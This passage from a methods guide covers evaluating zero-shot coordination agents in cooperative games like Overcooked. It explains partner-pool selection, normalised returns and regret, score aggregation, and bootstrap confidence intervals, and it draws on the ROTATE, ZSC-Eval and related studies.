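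ROTATE used a more direct check. It paired every test partner with each partner's best response and arranged the returns in a matrix, with each partner's return with its own best response on the diagonal. It dropped candidates whose diagonal and off-diagonal returns were similar, since these partners did about as well with a teammate trained for a different partner.

The following invented matrix shows how to read the results.

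| | A's best response | B's best response | C's best response | D's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner A** | 200 | 190 | 60 | 50 |
| **Partner B** | 120 | 190 | 40 | 60 |
| **Partner C** | 60 | 80 | 180 | 40 |
| **Partner D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 160 |

Partner A earns 190 points with B's best response, only 10 fewer than with its own, while partner B loses 70 points with A's best response. An ego agent that can play with B can therefore also play with A, but the reverse is not true, so the tester should keep B and drop A. C stays because it needs a best response of its own. D looks like the most distinctive partner, but it earns nothing with any teammate except its own best response, so it must pass the handover check before it can stay. Selecting partners for incompatibility will favour obstructive ones unless the tester checks for them. For this reason, ROTATE adjusted the training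 of its BRDiv test partners to avoid partners that did well with their own best response but scored near zero with others.

They give no figure for how similar two returns must be. Testers can use a more exact rule, which Rahman, Cui and Stone offer for generating training partners. Each partner must earn more with its own best response than with any other, by at least a set margin. A margin of 40 points, or two soups, would remove A from the example and keep B and C. The margin should be well above the random variation in the average returns, but a very large one would remove partners whose conventions overlap only in part.

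Each best response trained with only one partner, so a low off-diagonal return can come from unfamiliar states instead of a different convention. The matrix then exaggerates how different the partners are. For doubtful pairs, the tester can train one policy with both partners. If that policy plays the same way with both, and does nearly as well with each as that partner's own best response, the difference is superficial.

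Running the full matrix takes little compute compared with training the candidates. Sixty candidates make 3,600 pairings, or 36,000 games if each pairing plays five games in each seat. Training all 60 for 3 million timesteps each, which ROTATE's settings allow in Counter Circuit, takes the equivalent of 450,000 games, so the matrix adds 8%.

After pruning, the ROTATE pools contained 9 to 13 partners per task. The sixth task, Level-Based Foraging, is a game in which two agents collect food together.

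| Task | Self-play, some with shaping | BRDiv | Hand-written | Total | Best-response returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 62.5–100% of the food |
| Cramped Room | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 152–262 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 283–383 |
| Counter Circuit | 6 | 0 | 5 | 11 | 90–213 |
| Coordination Ring | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 97–286 |
| Forced Coordination | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 81–226 |

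The mix of sources is uneven because the researchers pruned by behaviour. Counter Circuit, for example, has no BRDiv partners, and Forced Coordination has only one hand-written partner. A tester who wants a fixed number of partners from each source has to prune each source separately.

Pruning also changes what the average score means. If 50 of 60 candidates walk clockwise and ten walk counterclockwise, a pool with one partner of each type gives the rarer convention half the weight. This weighting helps find weaknesses, but the resulting average does not estimate the score with a partner drawn at random from the candidates. The tester should publish how many candidates each selected partner represents, so that readers can calculate the average weighted by those counts.

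### Degrees of being held out

A partner can be new to the ego agent in several ways. Suppose the ego agent trained with partners whose shaping bonus for placing an onion ranged from 0 to 10 points.

| What is new | Example of a test partner | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| The partner seed | A bonus of 3, which a training partner also had | The agent copes with other results of the same training recipe |
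| The weights | A bonus of 7.4, which no training partner had | It copes with other preferences of the kind it practised with |
| The range or the events | A penalty of 20, or a bonus for putting onions on a counter | It copes with preferences outside its training |

Each row is normally a harder test than the one above, but partners trained with new reward weights can learn an old convention, and a new seed alone can lead to a different one. Wang and colleagues found in ZSC-Eval that populations from one method learned similar behaviour even when seeds, settings and network designs differed. But Rahman, Fosong and colleagues warn that partners from new seeds of the same method can behave differently enough to make cooperation hard.

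How held out the partners are also depends on the ego agent. For an HSP agent, the ZSC-Eval partners are mostly new samples of a kind it met in training, whereas a self-play agent has never trained with partners that have event preferences. A tester who compares several methods should therefore state how held out the partners are for each one.

If the training partners are available, the tester can measure novelty with the same kind of matrix, by pairing each test partner with the best responses to the training partners. If one of these best responses scores, say, 95% of what the test partner's own best response scores, the test partner is not meaningfully new. Such partners can stay in the pool, but the tester should report their results separately.

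### Separate partners for tuning

A partner also stops being held out if developers use scores with that partner to make decisions about the ego agent, such as its learning rate, its network size, when to stop training or which version of a method to publish. The ego agent never trains with the partner, but its developers have selected it for doing well with that partner.

The effect grows with the number of versions the developers try. Suppose 15 versions are equally good with partners in general, but their average normalised returns with one pool have a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 15 normally distributed values lies about 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 0.05 better than it is. With 50 versions, the overestimate is nearly 0.07. Retraining the winner with new seeds does not remove this error, because the chosen settings still suit that pool.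 Methods tuned by trying more versions therefore gain an unfair advantage in the comparison.

The ROTATE researchers tried 15 random settings per task for ROTATE and for each rival method, with two seeds per setting. Trying the same number of settings for every method limits any unfairness between them. But in describing the search, the researchers do not say which partners they used to score the settings, so readers can't rule out that they used the test partners. Yang and colleagues kept their test partners out of ego-agent training and chose some settings by grid search, which tries every combination from a list. They do not name the partners they used for that search either.

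A separate tuning pool, made with its own reward weights and seeds, keeps the test partners held out. If the tester instead splits one set of candidates into two pools, near-duplicates must all go into the same pool, or developers could tune an agent on a near-copy of a test partner. If a kitchen has only two workable conventions, both pools will contain them, and the tester should report this.

The tester must also fix the test pool before scoring any ego agent. Someone who has seen the scores may find plausible reasons to remove a partner that lowers the favoured method's score. All the checks above need only the candidates and their best responses, so the tester can run them without looking at an ego agent. The tester should publish a dated record of the thresholds, the final list of partners and a ranked list of reserves. If a selected partner later proves faulty, the next reserve replaces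 it and every ego agent plays the new partner.

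## Running the pairings and turning returns into a score

After fixing the partners and freezing every policy, the tester runs the games, adds up the base reward and divides it by what the best response earns with the same partner. Different ways of combining these figures into one number can reverse the ranking of two agents, so the tester should choose a method before seeing any scores.

### The schedule of games

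The ego agent from each training run plays with every partner, in both seats. With five training runs, 12 partners and five games per seat, this gives 5 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 600 games. Every competing method also plays 600 games, with the same partners, seats and episode seeds.

Published tests differ widely in size.

| Test | Partners | Games with each partner | Games per ego agent |
|---|---|---|---|
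| Yang and colleagues, cooking tasks | 12 | 10 (5 per seat) | 120 |
| Wang and colleagues, ROTATE | 9–13 | 64 | 576–832 |
| Wang and colleagues, ZSC-Eval, Overcooked | 20 or 30 | 50 | 1,000 or 1,500 |

ZSC-Eval repeats its Overcooked schedule for five training seeds, for a total of 5,000 or 7,500 games for each method in each kitchen. Larger teams need more pairings. For its football task, ZSC-Eval forms 168 combinations of six partners and plays ten games with each. Every combination needs its own best response.

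All 50 games with the same partner will be identical if the kitchen has no chance events, the cooks always start in the same places and both policies always take their most likely action. The extra games then add no information. The version of Overcooked in the ROTATE study avoids this by placing the cooks at random at the start of each episode.

An agent's score can depend on its seat even when both players share the reward. Yang and colleagues swap seats because their agents see only their own surroundings and each agent's training bonuses depend on its own actions, so the two roles may not be equivalent. In Asymmetric Advantages, the roles differ because of the layout. The left cook has the serving area beside the pots and the onions farther away, while the right cook has the reverse. Good teams therefore have the left cook serve and the right cook fill the pots. An ego agent tested only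 on the left could score well without having learned to fill a pot.

The tester should also divide the ego agent's return in each seat by the best-response return for the same seat. Suppose the best response to a partner earns 300 points from the left seat and 150 from the right, and the ego agent earns 240 and 60. Its normalised returns are 0.80 and 0.40, which average 0.60. Dividing the totals gives 300/450, or 0.67, which understates the agent's weakness in the right seat because the left seat has more points to earn.

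Shared episode seeds give every method the same starting positions and chance events. In Level-Based Foraging, for example, the players and the food start in random places. Without shared seeds, a method whose players happened to start near food would look better than it is. The environment needs its own random-number generator, because if the policies draw their actions from the same one, two methods that act differently may soon face different chance events.

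ROTATE's ego agents store everything they observe during an episode and use it to infer how a partner behaves. The tester has to clear that memory before every game. Otherwise, later games measure how well the ego agent has learned its partner's behaviour from earlier games, which is no longer zero-shot coordination.

The tester must also decide in advance which saved version of each ego agent to test, normally the final one. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, show how inconsistent choices distorted comparisons on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games. Some researchers had reported the highest score from several evaluations, and others the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older method, DER, by the rule used for CURL, it came out far above CURL's published result, although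 CURL had previously seemed better.

Finally, the tester should save one row per game, with the method, training seed, partner, seat, episode seed and base reward. Every summary below can then be recalculated without playing the games again.

### Why the score counts only the base reward

The shaped partners each learned from a different reward, so their shaped returns have no common scale. Suppose a partner that earned a 10-point bonus in training for every onion it took from the dispenser now plays with two ego agents.

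| | Soups delivered | Onions taken by the partner | Base return | Partner's shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With ego agent 1** | 8 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| **With ego agent 2** | 3 | 30 | 60 | 360 |

The second team scored more than twice as high as the first on the partner's shaped return, although it delivered fewer than half as many soups. A partner with a penalty for taking onions would distort the score in the opposite direction, and an average over the two partners would have no clear meaning.

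The ego agent's own shaped return is no better as a score. In the burrito kitchen of Yang and colleagues, an agent receives bonuses only for its own actions, and these bonuses shrink towards zero during training. The same game would therefore get a different score depending on which player the tester scored and which stage of training the bonus weights came from. The ROTATE study trains every method with bonuses but counts only the 20 points for each soup in its reported results.

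The tester still has to state how the base reward was counted. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards, but the test should not. With a discount factor of 0.99, a soup delivered at timestep 300 would count for about 1 point instead of 20. The tester also has to state whether a score counts the whole team's points or, as in the burrito kitchen, one agent's half, because the raw scores for identical play would differ by a factor of two. Normalising removes this difference, provided the ego agent's return and the best response's return are counted the same way.

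### Normalised return and cooperative regret

For an ego agent E and a partner p with approximate best response BR(p), the normalised return is

N(E, p) = J(E, p) / J(BR(p), p)

ZSC-Eval calls this ratio, combined over all partners, Best Response Proximity. It criticises the usual mean return because that measure does not show how close an agent came to the best possible return or account for how much more some partners can achieve than others.

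The football results illustrate the first objection. Agents trained with TrajeDi, a method that encourages variety among the training partners, averaged 0.40 goals per game, which looks poor, but their Best Response Proximity was 0.81, so they came fairly close to what the trained best responses achieved. Plain self-play agents averaged 0.09 goals, with a proximity of 0.20.

Yang and colleagues' agents averaged 249.0 points in an open burrito kitchen and 25.4 in one that forces the cooks to cooperate. These raw returns don't show whether the agents coordinated badly in the second kitchen or whether no agent could have scored much with those partners. The researchers had trained a best response alongside every partner, so they could have reported normalised returns too.

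Cooperative regret uses a difference instead of a ratio. In the ROTATE study, it is the return that the ego agent failed to earn:

CR(E, p) = J(BR(p), p) − J(E, p)

The equation N = 1 − CR / J(BR(p), p) links the two measures. They rank agents in the same order for any single partner, but their rankings can differ when there are several partners.

This example uses the estimated best-response returns that the ROTATE paper reports for three of its Counter Circuit partners. The returns for ego agents A and B are invented.

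| Partner | Best-response return | A: return | A: normalised | A: regret | B: return | B: normalised | B: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles the counter | 213.1 | 190 | 0.89 | 23.1 | 120 | 0.56 | 93.1 |
| Shaped to pass onions | 115.9 | 40 | 0.35 | 75.9 | 100 | 0.86 | 15.9 |
| Hand-written | 95.0 | 60 | 0.63 | 35.0 | 70 | 0.74 | 25.0 |
| **Mean** | 141.3 | **96.7** | **0.62** | **44.7** | **96.7** | **0.72** | **44.7** |

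Both agents average 96.7 points, but B's mean normalised return is higher by 0.10. A earns most of its points with the circling partner, where the most points are available, but with the passing partner it earns barely a third of the points possible. In the raw average, A's high score with the circling partner offsets its poor result with the passing partner.

Average regret does not separate the agents either. The best-response returns are the same for both, so average regret always gives the same ranking as average return. Dividing each agent's total return of 290 by the total best-response return of 424 gives 0.68 for both, so the tester must divide each return by the best-response return for that partner before averaging.

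Which agent has the worse failure also depends on the measure. B has the largest regret, 93.1 points with the circling partner, while A has the lowest normalised return, 0.35 with the passing partner. If every lost soup matters equally, regret is the better measure. A test of whether an agent can work with different partners should give each partner equal weight, so normalised return suits it better.

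Even the best possible agent may be unable to score 1 with every partner. The ROTATE paper describes a game in which two agents each pick one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they pick different ones. One partner always picks the first object and another always picks the second. An ego agent that picks the second object with probability p succeeds with probability p alongside the first partner and 1 − p alongside the other, so it averages 0.5 across the two whatever the value of p. In a longer game, the agent can watch its partner and adapt, but the time this takes lowers its score. A tester who wants a more realistic ceiling can train one extra agent with all the test partners and report its score as a reference, but must not enter that agent in the test.

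### When the best response is not the best

The denominator is the weakest part of the score, because an error in a trained best response changes the score of every ego agent.

ROTATE's check on best responses to its generated partners, described earlier, shows how much the choice of best response can change a normalised return. With one partner, the original best response earned 113.4 points and a newly trained one earned 136.8. An ego agent that earned 100 points with this partner would have a normalised return of 0.88 if divided by the original's score and 0.73 if divided by the new one's. With another partner, the original earned 178.4 and the new one 149.3, so the same 100 points would give 0.56 or 0.67.

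An ego agent can also beat the supposed best response. While ROTATE was training in Asymmetric Advantages, the estimated regret stayed below zero after the eighth round of new partners, so the ego agent got higher returns with each new partner than the partner's own best response did. The researchers attribute this partly to a capable ego agent and partly to best responses that had not trained long enough.

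In its final test, the ROTATE study handles this problem by raising a partner's best-response return whenever any policy it tests earns more. This is better than capping scores at 1, because the higher return shows that the old figure was too low. But it makes every score depend on which other methods were tested. If a third agent joins the example above and earns 130 points with the passing partner, the best-response return rises from 115.9 to 130. B's mean then falls from 0.72 to 0.69 and A's from 0.62 to 0.61, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08 even though neither agent has changed.

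A normalised return of 0.70 in one paper therefore can't be compared with 0.70 in another, even if both used the same partners. Sometimes even two scores in the same paper aren't comparable. ROTATE tested its agents with an imitation model of human players and divided their returns by the return the model earned when paired with a copy of itself. A copy is not necessarily a good teammate, so a score of 0.87 on that scale does not mean that the agent came within 13% of the best possible result.

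Raising the figure also introduces a bias, because the highest of many averages is partly due to luck, and this effect grows as more methods are tested. A policy that sets a new record should therefore play a fresh set of games with that partner, and only its average from those games should count.

The tester can limit the remaining damage as follows:

- Train at least three best responses to each partner with different seeds, and use the one that scores highest in a fresh set of games.
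- Fix these returns before testing any ego agent.
- If an ego agent beats one in the fresh games, raise it and recalculate the scores of every method.
- Publish the best-response returns and the raw returns for each partner, so that later researchers can divide old and new results by the same figures.

### What should count as zero

When a team's return is divided by the best-response return, the score is zero only if the team earns nothing. Some partners can deliver soup alone, so an ego agent can get credit for its partner's work. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, each cook can reach everything needed to make a soup. When paired with one group of hand-written partners, Jing and colleagues' random agent, mentioned earlier, scored almost as much as trained models.

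A second reference point corrects for this. On the Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues explain, researchers usually give a random agent a score of 0 and an average human a score of 1. The equivalent for a partner p is

(J(E, p) − J(random, p)) / (J(BR(p), p) − J(random, p))

Suppose a partner's team earns 100 points with a random teammate, 140 with the ego agent and 200 with the best response. The simple ratio is 140/200 = 0.70. But the ego agent adds only 40 points over the random teammate, while the best response adds 100, so the corrected score is 40/100 = 0.40.

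The correction becomes unreliable when the random agent and the best response earn similar returns with a partner, because a small error in either return then changes the score a lot. The tester should have removed such a partner during selection. In kitchens where neither cook can deliver soup alone, such as Forced Coordination, the random agent earns close to nothing, so the simple ratio is good enough.

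### Combining the scores

Suppose agents P and Q each play with 12 partners and have the following normalised returns, which are invented.

| | Three partners | Six partners | Three partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent P** | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **Agent Q** | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

P fails almost completely with a quarter of its partners, while Q does reasonably well with all of them. Which agent ranks higher depends on which of the common summaries is used.

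| Summary | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Worst partner | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Share of partners with a score above 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| Chance of beating the other agent with a random partner | 75% | 25% |

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Here, the lowest quarter is exactly the scores from the three partners with which P fails. Pooling several training runs does not help. If five runs of P's method all fail with the same three partners, the pool contains 60 scores, and the interquartile mean drops the lowest 15, which are all the failures.

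The interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend, suits a partner pool less well than the benchmarks they studied. In those benchmarks, one game can produce an enormous normalised score and dominate the mean. They also point out that the median varies a lot between sets of training runs and would not change if an agent scored zero on nearly half of the tasks. The interquartile mean avoids the extreme scores and is steadier than the median. But in a partner pool, a normalised return can hardly rise above 1 if the best responses are any good, so there are no enormous scores to exclude. The extreme values are nearly all low, and those results matter most in a test of coordination.

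ZSC-Eval summarises Best Response Proximity with the interquartile mean. It acknowledges that one number cannot show how much results vary between partners, and recommends also reporting the range of the middle half of the scores. But both measures leave out the lowest quarter of the scores.

The mean includes every failure, but strong results with other partners can mask one that the worst-partner score would show. In the ROTATE study, COLE and PAIRED, which trains the ego agent with partners built to expose its weaknesses, both averaged 101.6 points in Coordination Ring. Their normalised returns with their worst partners were 0.22 and 0.33 respectively. In Counter Circuit, ROTATE and PAIRED had the same median, 0.635, but averaged 83.2 and 75.3 points.

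The worst-partner score depends on a single partner, so one obstructive partner or one badly estimated best response can determine it. It also tends to fall as the pool grows, so scores from pools of different sizes can't be compared. Averaging over the worst quarter of partners gives a steadier score.

With several training runs, the tester should take each run's score with its worst partner, then average those scores. Suppose one run scores 0 with partner 1 and 0.8 with partner 2, while another run does the reverse. Each agent fails completely with one partner, and anyone using the method would be using one of these agents. The average worst-partner score is 0, but averaging the runs first gives 0.4 with each partner, which wrongly suggests a mediocre agent with no serious weakness.

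The last row of the table follows the probability of improvement, which the ROTATE paper also reports. It is the chance that a random training run of one method scores higher than a random run of another with a random partner. The measure ignores the size of each win, so P comes out ahead for beating Q by 0.02 with six partners, and its collapse with three others counts only as three losses. The fifth row is one point on a performance profile, a curve that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, which gives the share of scores above each threshold. P's failures would show up as a gap at the low end of the curve.

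For a test with shaped partners, the best main figure is the mean normalised return, using weights for each kind of partner that the tester chose beforehand. The report should also give the worst-partner score and name that partner. To limit the effect of one unusual training run, a tester can average over the partners within each run and then take the interquartile mean across runs. This still counts every partner but may leave out a failed run, so the report should also list the result of each run. Each of these figures needs a confidence interval.

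### A table with one row per partner

No single number can replace the results for individual partners. With only 9 to 30 partners, a full table fits on a page. For each partner, it should give:

- the kind of partner and its main habit, such as circling the counter
- the best-response return in each seat
- each method's raw and normalised return in each seat, averaged over its training runs
- the lowest score of any training run

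Such a breakdown can correct conclusions drawn from group averages. In the ROTATE study, for example, Fictitious Co-Play did well with partners trained by a standard learning algorithm, but not with the Counter Circuit partners in that group that were shaped to pass onions. An average over the whole group would have hidden this weakness. Wang and colleagues note that without extra rewards, the algorithm had learned to carry onions around the counter. Fictitious Co-Play had therefore probably seldom trained with partners that passed them.

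## Putting confidence intervals on the result

A mean normalised return of 0.65 would come out a little differently if the tester repeated the experiment. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true score, calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true score in 95% of repetitions. A repetition could mean playing new episodes with the same policies, training new ego agents, or bringing in new partners as well. In the example below, the interval for new partners is about 14 times as wide as the interval for new episodes, so readers can't interpret an interval unless they know which kind of repetition it assumes.

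### What "over seeds" can mean

Many papers say only that they computed an interval "over seeds". That phrase fits at least three different calculations.

| What the tester resamples | What the interval describes |
|---|---|
| Episode seeds | How the same ego agents would score with the same partners in other games |
| Training seeds | How newly trained ego agents would score with the same partners |
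| Training seeds and partners | How newly trained ego agents would score with other partners of the same kinds |

The variation a confidence interval should cover depends on the claim. Researchers who propose a training method have to include variation between training runs, because other people will run the method again and get different agents. A company that plans to release one frozen agent can ignore variation between the agent's training seeds, but it has to include variation between partners, because the agent will meet new ones.

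Fictitious Co-Play and other two-stage methods train a population of partners, then train an ego agent with them. If researchers repeat only the second stage six times, all six ego agents inherit any gaps in the same population. A confidence interval over those six runs leaves out the variation that would come from retraining the partners.

### How much each source of error matters

Suppose a tester trains six ego agents with one method and plays each of them with ten held-out partners for 64 episodes per pair, or 3,840 episodes. The normalised return in one episode is the method's true average plus four deviations, whose standard deviations are invented for this example.

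| Deviation | Standard deviation | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| How strong this training run is overall | 0.06 | 6 |
| How easy this partner is to work with | 0.20 | 10 |
| How well this training run suits this partner | 0.10 | 60 |
| Luck in this episode | 0.30 | 3,840 |

If the deviations are independent, the variance of the overall average is the sum of each squared standard deviation divided by its number of separate draws:

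0.06²/6 + 0.20²/10 + 0.10²/60 + 0.30²/3,840

For an approximate 95% interval, the tester adds up only the terms that would change in the repetition, takes the square root of the sum and multiplies it by 1.96. This gives the half-width, the distance from the average to either end of the interval.

| What is new in the repetition | Half-width | Interval around 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 0.009 | 0.64 to 0.66 |
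| Episodes and ego agents | 0.055 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Episodes, ego agents and partners | 0.136 | 0.51 to 0.79 |

A common mistake is to treat all 3,840 episodes as independent. A single episode's score has a standard deviation of √(0.06² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.30²) = 0.379, so assuming independence gives a half-width of 1.96 × 0.379/√3,840 = 0.012. This is less than a quarter of the correct half-width for retrained ego agents and less than a tenth of that for new partners.

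The same formula shows where extra effort would help. Each of the last three rows below doubles the number of games.

| Design | Half-width, same partners | Half-width, new partners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 training runs, 10 partners, 64 episodes | 0.055 | 0.136 |
| 128 episodes per pairing | 0.055 | 0.135 |
| 12 training runs | 0.039 | 0.130 |
| 20 partners | 0.052 | 0.102 |

Doubling the number of episodes barely narrows the intervals. Cutting it from 64 to 8 would widen the first interval only from 0.055 to 0.061. Spare computing time is better used to train more ego agents to support a claim about retraining, or more partners to support a claim about new partners.

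To estimate these standard deviations from real results, the tester makes a table of average scores with one row per training run and one column per partner. The tester subtracts each cell's row and column averages from its score, then adds the overall average. The residual variance is the sum of the squares of these 60 remainders divided by (6 − 1) × (10 − 1) = 45. The variance of the row averages minus a tenth of the residual variance estimates the squared standard deviation for training runs. The variance of the column averages minus a sixth of the residual variance estimates the squared standard deviation for partners. The tester treats a negative estimate as zero.

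### The percentile bootstrap

The bootstrap gives an interval directly from the scores, without a formula for each source of error. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) describe the percentile version in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* and recommend it as the default for most comparisons. When the ego agents are retrained and the partners stay the same, it works as follows.

1. Average each ego agent's scores over episodes, seats and partners, which leaves one number per training run.
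2. Draw six of the six numbers at random with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Compute the average of the draw.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 averages and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

Suppose the six run averages are 0.55, 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.66 and 0.70, with a mean of 0.63. One draw might contain 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65, 0.66 and 0.70, which average 0.627. The full procedure gives an interval of about 0.59 to 0.67.

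If the main statistic is not a mean, the tester keeps each run's full row of partner scores, draws whole rows instead of single numbers, and recomputes the statistic from the rows in each draw.

### Why resampling separately for each partner goes wrong

Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap for benchmarks with several tasks. It draws training runs with replacement separately for each task, combines the draws into one overall score, and repeats this many times. The method suits their Atari benchmark because researchers train a new agent for every game, so the third run on one game is unrelated to the third run on another.

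In the ROTATE study, Wang and colleagues applied this method to held-out partners. They treated each partner as a separate task because a new partner changes how the game responds to the ego agent. They then resampled the training seeds separately for each partner. They used six training runs for the main comparison and three for the other experiments.

But here the same trained agent plays with every partner. If the third run produced a weak agent, its scores will tend to be low in every column. Separate resampling breaks that link, because one draw can combine the third run's result with partner A, the fifth run's result with partner B and so on. Differences in the overall strength of the runs then largely cancel out, as if the tester had trained 60 ego agents instead of six. In the example, the half-width becomes

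1.96 × √((0.06² + 0.10² + 0.30²/64)/60) = 0.031

instead of 0.055.

Suppose one training run scores 0.8 with all ten partners and another scores 0.4 with all ten. A third run could plausibly produce a strong agent or a weak one. Drawing whole runs reflects this uncertainty, since half of all draws contain the same run twice and average 0.8 or 0.4. Drawing runs separately for each partner understates it, because this nearly always mixes the two runs and gives an average close to 0.6.

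ROTATE's confidence intervals are probably too narrow, though its published averages and its first place on five of six tasks are unaffected. If some training runs are better than others with every partner, the intervals are too narrow by a factor of up to the square root of the number of partners, which is 3.0 to 3.6 for ROTATE's pools of 9 to 13. If the runs do not differ in overall strength, the intervals are correct. They could be too wide if runs that do well with clockwise partners do badly with counterclockwise ones, because the runs' averages would then vary less than their separate scores suggest.

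For a mean, the correction is simply to average each run over the partners before resampling, as in step 1 above. Wang and colleagues used rliable, the software library that Agarwal and colleagues published. It would give the right interval if given one column of run averages instead of one column per partner.

### Resampling whole rows and whole columns

All the intervals in the previous section hold the partners fixed. To allow for new partners, the tester resamples both the training runs and the partners. Suppose three training runs have these average scores with three partners.

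| | Partner A | Partner B | Partner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Run 2** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **Run 3** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The overall average is 0.60. Suppose the tester draws runs 1, 1 and 3, and partners A, C and C. The score of run 1 with partner C then counts four times, because both the run and the partner appear twice. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) states the general rule: if a row appears A times and a column B times, their cell counts A × B times. The new average is

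(2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3)/9 = 0.57

The tester repeats the draw 10,000 times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as before. Each draw uses one list of partners for all the runs, so a difficult partner stays difficult for every ego agent.

This method, which Owen named in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), is an approximation. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites McCullagh's proof that no bootstrap can be exact for this kind of table, and his finding that resampling rows and columns independently slightly overstates the variance. With few rows and columns, there is also an error in the other direction, because a bootstrap from six runs captures on average only 5/6 of the variance between runs. In the example with six runs and ten partners, the two errors nearly cancel, and the expected half-width is about 0.133 instead of 0.136.

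*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method gives valid intervals for means and other smooth summaries as the table grows, but the worst-partner score is not smooth. With ten partners, 35% of draws leave out the worst one, and no draw can contain a partner worse than those in the pool. For that score, the tester should keep the partners fixed, resample only the training runs and say so.

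If the pool contains several kinds of partner, the tester should draw separately within each kind, for example six times from the six shaped partners and three times from the three hand-written ones. Otherwise some draws will contain no hand-written partners. The resulting interval applies to new partners of the same kinds, but not to new kinds of partner.

The interval also assumes that the partners are a random sample, but a pool selected for variety is not one. Two pools selected by the same rules would probably be more alike than two random samples, so the interval may be somewhat too wide as an estimate of how much the result would vary if the whole selection process were repeated.

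### A published example

Simmons and colleagues set a good example. They trained ten ego agents per method in separate runs and paired each with 15 held-out partners of each kind. Every pair played the same 20 starting positions twice. The researchers first averaged each pair's 40 episodes, because these are repeated measurements of the same pair. They warn that resampling the episodes directly would make the intervals several times too narrow. They then drew ego agents and partners with replacement 5,000 times, using the same partners for all ten ego agents in each draw. Drawing partners separately for each ego agent would have understated the error from the choice of partners by a factor of about √10, or 3.2.

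The first set of intervals is for the change in each method's score when its agents switch from the kind of partner they trained with to the three other kinds.

| Ego agents trained with | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like partners | +63.1 | 23.1 to 125.3 |
| Population-based training | −34.9 | −58.3 to −15.8 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | −47.6 | −70.7 to −28.9 |
| One jointly trained partner | −19.9 | −51.1 to 5.5 |

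Each draw used the same ego agents to compute both scores in the subtraction. An unusually strong agent raises both scores, so its overall strength mostly cancels out in the difference.

The first interval is very wide and extends much further above the estimate than below it. The scores ego agents earn with human-like partners have a standard deviation of more than 100 points across partners, compared with 7 to 29 points for the other kinds. With only 15 human-like partners, the choice of partners alone adds a half-width of about 1.96 × 100/√15 = 51 points. Printing both ends of a bootstrap interval is better than writing "63.1 ± 51", which would hide the lopsided shape.

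All these intervals hold the 20 starting positions fixed, as the researchers state. If those positions happened to favour one method, the intervals would not show it. A larger set of shared starting positions would reduce this risk.

### Comparing two methods

Readers who compare methods by checking whether their intervals overlap can miss a real difference. Suppose two methods average 0.65 and 0.55, each with the half-width of 0.136 from the earlier example. Their intervals, 0.51 to 0.79 and 0.41 to 0.69, overlap heavily. But most of their width comes from not knowing how difficult new partners will be, and a difficult partner lowers the scores of both methods.

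The tester should therefore compute an interval for the difference:

1. Draw one list of partners with replacement, and use it for both methods.
2. Draw six training runs of method A and, independently, six of method B.
3. Average each method's scores over its own runs and the shared partners, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

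If every partner is equally difficult for both methods, the partner term cancels. The half-width is then about 0.055 × √2 = 0.078, and the interval for the difference of 0.10 runs from 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes zero. If the methods do badly with different partners, less of the error cancels and the interval is wider.

Simmons and colleagues paired results by partner in this way when they compared their human-like method with each of the others. For each comparison, they used only kinds of partner that neither method had trained with.

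| Human-like method compared with | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | −4.5 | −11.4 to 1.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | +4.0 | −1.8 to 10.0 |
| One jointly trained partner | +27.5 | 8.7 to 52.7 |

The benefit of pairing is clearest with the human-like partners. The method that trained with such partners beat Fictitious Co-Play by 20.8 points, with an interval of 0.1 to 43.7. Without pairing, the variation among partners would have given each method's score an interval of at least ±51 points and the difference an interval of about ±72.

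An interval that includes zero does not show that two methods are equal. Simmons and colleagues conclude that training with delayed and inconsistent partners "costs nothing" when the agent plays with competent partners, but their comparison with population-based training is compatible with a loss of up to 11.4 points. In Agarwal and colleagues' Atari experiments, the interval for the improvement of one method, SPR, over another, DER, included zero with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs showed that the improvement was real. To claim that two methods are equally good, a tester should state beforehand how large a difference would matter, such as 0.05, and then check that the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

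Training runs of different methods should not normally be paired, even if they use the same seed. Agarwal and colleagues ran one method 100 times, then again with the same 100 seeds, and found only a small correlation between the two sets of scores, because GPU calculations are not fully repeatable. Pairing makes sense only if two runs share something substantial, such as the same population of training partners.

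With many methods, some intervals will exclude zero by chance. Seven methods give 21 pairwise comparisons, so if all seven were equally good, about one interval would exclude zero on average. The tester should name the few comparisons that matter before the test and describe the others as exploratory.

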